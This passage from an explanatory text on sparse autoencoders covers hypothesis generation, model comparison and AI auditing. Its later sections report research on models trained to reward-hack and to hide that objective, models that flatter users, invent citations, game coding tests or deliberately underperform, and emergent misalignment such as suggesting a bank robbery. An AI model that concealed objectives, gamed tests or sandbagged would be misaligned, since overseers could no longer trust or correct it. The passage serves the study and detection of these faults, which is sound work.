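In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues developed HypotheSAEs, the method described earlier for finding what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on headlines.

They also proved how much predictive power can be lost when a description replaces a latent. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and call the gap the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then

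gap for the description ≥ gap for the latent − error

error = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the smaller of precision and recall when the description is compared with the latent, and q is the smaller of the share of texts without the described concept and the share that do not activate the latent. Suppose a latent activates on 10% of headlines, and those headlines win click comparisons 30 percentage points more often than others. If the described concept also occurs in 10% of headlines and m is 0.9, the error is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so headlines that fit the description must win at least 19 points more often. If m is only 0.5, the error is 0.56 and the formula does not guarantee any advantage, although the hypothesis may still be right.

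Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, and the researchers selected the topics that best predicted the outcome. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three data sets. A language model then marked which new texts fitted each hypothesis, and the researchers counted the hypotheses that predicted the outcome after controlling for the other 19.

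| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches | Time for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

These are among the best practical results for SAEs. The method takes little computation because the SAE needs only about a thousand latents and processes each text once, while NLParam and HypoGeniC query a language model about every training example. To limit the number of queries, the researchers gave those two methods at most 20,000 examples, compared with 114,000 speeches for the SAE. The SAE had its largest lead on the headlines, where every method could use all the training data.

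BERTopic comes closer to the SAE when the hidden concepts are topics. In a test on bills from Congress, where the researchers knew the right answers, its hypotheses had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the SAE's. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the SAE, but partly by using hypotheses such as disappointment with the overall experience, which nearly repeats the rating. By default, HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to propose its hypotheses. A newer model that can read far more examples at once might do better.

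Some of the SAE's findings went beyond earlier research on the same data. Researchers had previously used a language model to propose five hypotheses about the headlines, which people then checked. Those five predicted the winning headline with an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the SAE's 15 hypotheses raised this to 0.70. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, while headlines that discussed environmental issues or asked the reader a question got fewer. The site had randomly chosen which of an article's headlines each user saw, so the headlines caused the differences in clicks. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the method can't show which difference mattered.

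The speeches gave a similar result. Economists had already identified 300 phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speakers, and counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised this to 0.74. The phrase list showed that Democrats mentioned oil companies more often, and the related SAE hypothesis was that Democrats criticised these companies.

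The same approach can find problems in the data used to train chatbots. Peng and colleagues describe a study that looked for the qualities people preferred when choosing between two answers. People chose toxic answers surprisingly often, and they often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Training a model on these choices without checking them might teach it both preferences.

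Later work makes the method more flexible. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for other known variables when selecting latents, so a researcher could ask, for instance, what distinguishes the two parties' speeches on the same topic. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates and tests many hypotheses using an SAE already trained on other text.

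### Comparing texts and models

Researchers can also use an SAE to look for differences between two collections of text when nobody has labelled an outcome. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and recorded how strongly each text activated each of about 61,000 latents that had descriptions. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from people or from any other AI system. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had worked on DeepMind's negative results, were among the researchers.

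They used this to compare different chatbots' answers to the same prompts. A latent that fired on many more answers from one chatbot suggested a difference, and a language model then checked every answer for it. Grok-4, for example, clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. The SAE's hypotheses identified larger differences on average than those of two methods that used only a language model. Those methods also required language models to process two to eight times as many tokens, assuming that an SAE is already available.

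This advantage may depend on how well researchers design the language-model method. Elias Kempf, Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2026 that simple language-model baselines are competitive for comparing models.

Finding unexpected pairs of properties is harder, because tens of thousands of latents form billions of pairs. For latents i and j, Jiang and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information:

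NPMI = log( p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ) / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts that activate each latent, and p(i, j) is the share that activate both. The result is 1 if two latents each activate on 1% of texts and always activate together, and 0 if they activate independently. The researchers looked for pairs with high values but dissimilar descriptions, which ruled out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

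To test the method, the researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts included Croatian writing full of emojis and baseball rules explained in slang. The SAE found the planted combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the order of the texts changed.

They then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with a latent for hope in the answers, because many of the mathematical answers ended with "I hope it is correct." Tulu 3 had learned to add this sentence, and also added it to answers to some programming questions, especially those that had several parts and involved a character. The language-model baseline missed this pattern. A simple count of repeated phrases would probably have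 found the sentence, but the SAE was more useful for working out which kinds of prompt led to it.

### The hidden-objective game

Faults in AI models can be harder to find than faults in data, because a model may be trained not to reveal them. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. They also trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with a range of tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

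This doesn't show that the teams needed SAEs, because semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline. An investigator who suspects that a model is gaming its training can search the training data for texts about that. Marks concludes that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

Semantic search needs access to the training data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. It can also return descriptions of a behaviour instead of examples of it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary semantic search returned a text about loops, while their SAE-based search returned a text that repeated the same French words. Across six collections, the SAE search generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining it with the best alternative worked better than either alone.

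### Persona latents

OpenAI used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025, when training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that other narrow training has the same effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

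To find the cause of the misbehaviour, the researchers first ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and recorded the activity of an SAE's 2.1 million latents. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most to see which made it misbehave. Finally, they read the texts that activated the ten latents with the strongest effects.

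The strongest latent fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm or to deliberately bad advice. Raising the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other traits.

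The latent also seemed to work as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored 0%. A rise in the latent's activity is useful evidence of a problem in the training data, but a developer would still need to know how often harmless changes in training raise it.

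Researchers could have found part of the explanation by reading the reasoning that OpenAI's reasoning models write out. After training that rewarded bad answers, some of these models described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" or named other characters. OpenAI says that reading this reasoning is useful with current models but may not remain so, and that it doesn't work for models such as GPT-4o, which don't produce it. The SAE had an advantage with such models, and it also provided a latent that researchers could adjust to test the explanation.

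A simpler way to find a direction is to average the difference between the two models' activations. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods of this kind, though this was an impression from their own work and not a measured comparison. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* computes the average difference in two smaller models, then uses an SAE to identify the latents most closely related to it. These included latents for villains and for gaslighting, so the SAE helped people understand a direction that they could find without it.

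Repairing the model didn't require an SAE either. Training on a few hundred correct examples removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even when the examples came from a different subject. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that steering can also repair the model. The latent whose activity had fallen most was related to the model's usual role as a helpful assistant, and raising its activity again brought the misalignment score below 1%.

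Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. People already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after brief training. The researchers reduced their reliance on knowing about the misbehaviour by ranking latents using only the training examples, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read. But testing which of the 100 caused harm still required knowing what harm to look for.

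Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed the need for a second model when choosing latents. They asked the misbehaving model the same questions several times and sorted its answers into good and bad. For each latent, they estimated how much its direction had contributed to each answer:

contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

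Here d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activations on the prompt and ā is their average over many other prompts. The gradient g describes how a small change in the activations would affect the loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. Suppose the activations measure 5 along d, compared with an average of 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. The contribution is then 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. The researchers looked for latents that contributed much more to the bad answers than to the good ones.

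The researchers applied this method to one model with emergent misalignment and to another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first for both. It fired on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it made answers provocative and extreme. Nobody had expected the two faults to share a cause. More of the top 100 latents could change the misbehaviour than when the researchers chose latents by how much their activity differed between two models. This comparison shows that the new selection method is better, but it doesn't test whether the SAE helped, because both methods used one. The formula works for any direction, so someone could also try it on the model's own neurons.

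### Audits with planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues tested SAEs against other auditing tools on a much larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, defending Russia's interests or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

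| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model had to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

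The three most successful tools only needed to send text to the model and read its output. Each used a second language model to produce a wide variety of inputs. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, found the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens where those latents had no common theme. Activation oracles did better. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. They beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours but were less successful overall than the best text-based tools.

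An SAE clearly helped in one case, in which some models criticised proposed AI laws when a user asked about a specific one. In models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in eight using SAE latents about regulation and government as clues. But activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and two of the text-based tools did so in 15 each.

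In another case, the agent failed to use good evidence from the SAE. One model wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem, and the active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might have followed the clue, so the SAE's poor result may be partly due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between the evidence a tool provides and what the agent uses to narrow as agents improve.

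How the agent used the SAE may also matter. Jiang and colleagues got their good results from SAEs for the same model and layer, also made by Goodfire, but they compared how often latents fired in different collections. OpenAI compared activity before and after training. The auditing tool instead reported the most active latents in one model, many of which are active in any normal conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an agent compared activations before and after training and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than prompt-based methods did. This supports comparing models, but the comparison doesn't require an SAE.

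Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Asking a model to continue a text worked in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because the task resembled their training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An earlier auditing game gives another reason not to rely on questioning alone, because investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

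Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. There is less evidence from audits of real products. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, SAEs did no better than a pair of contrasting prompts.
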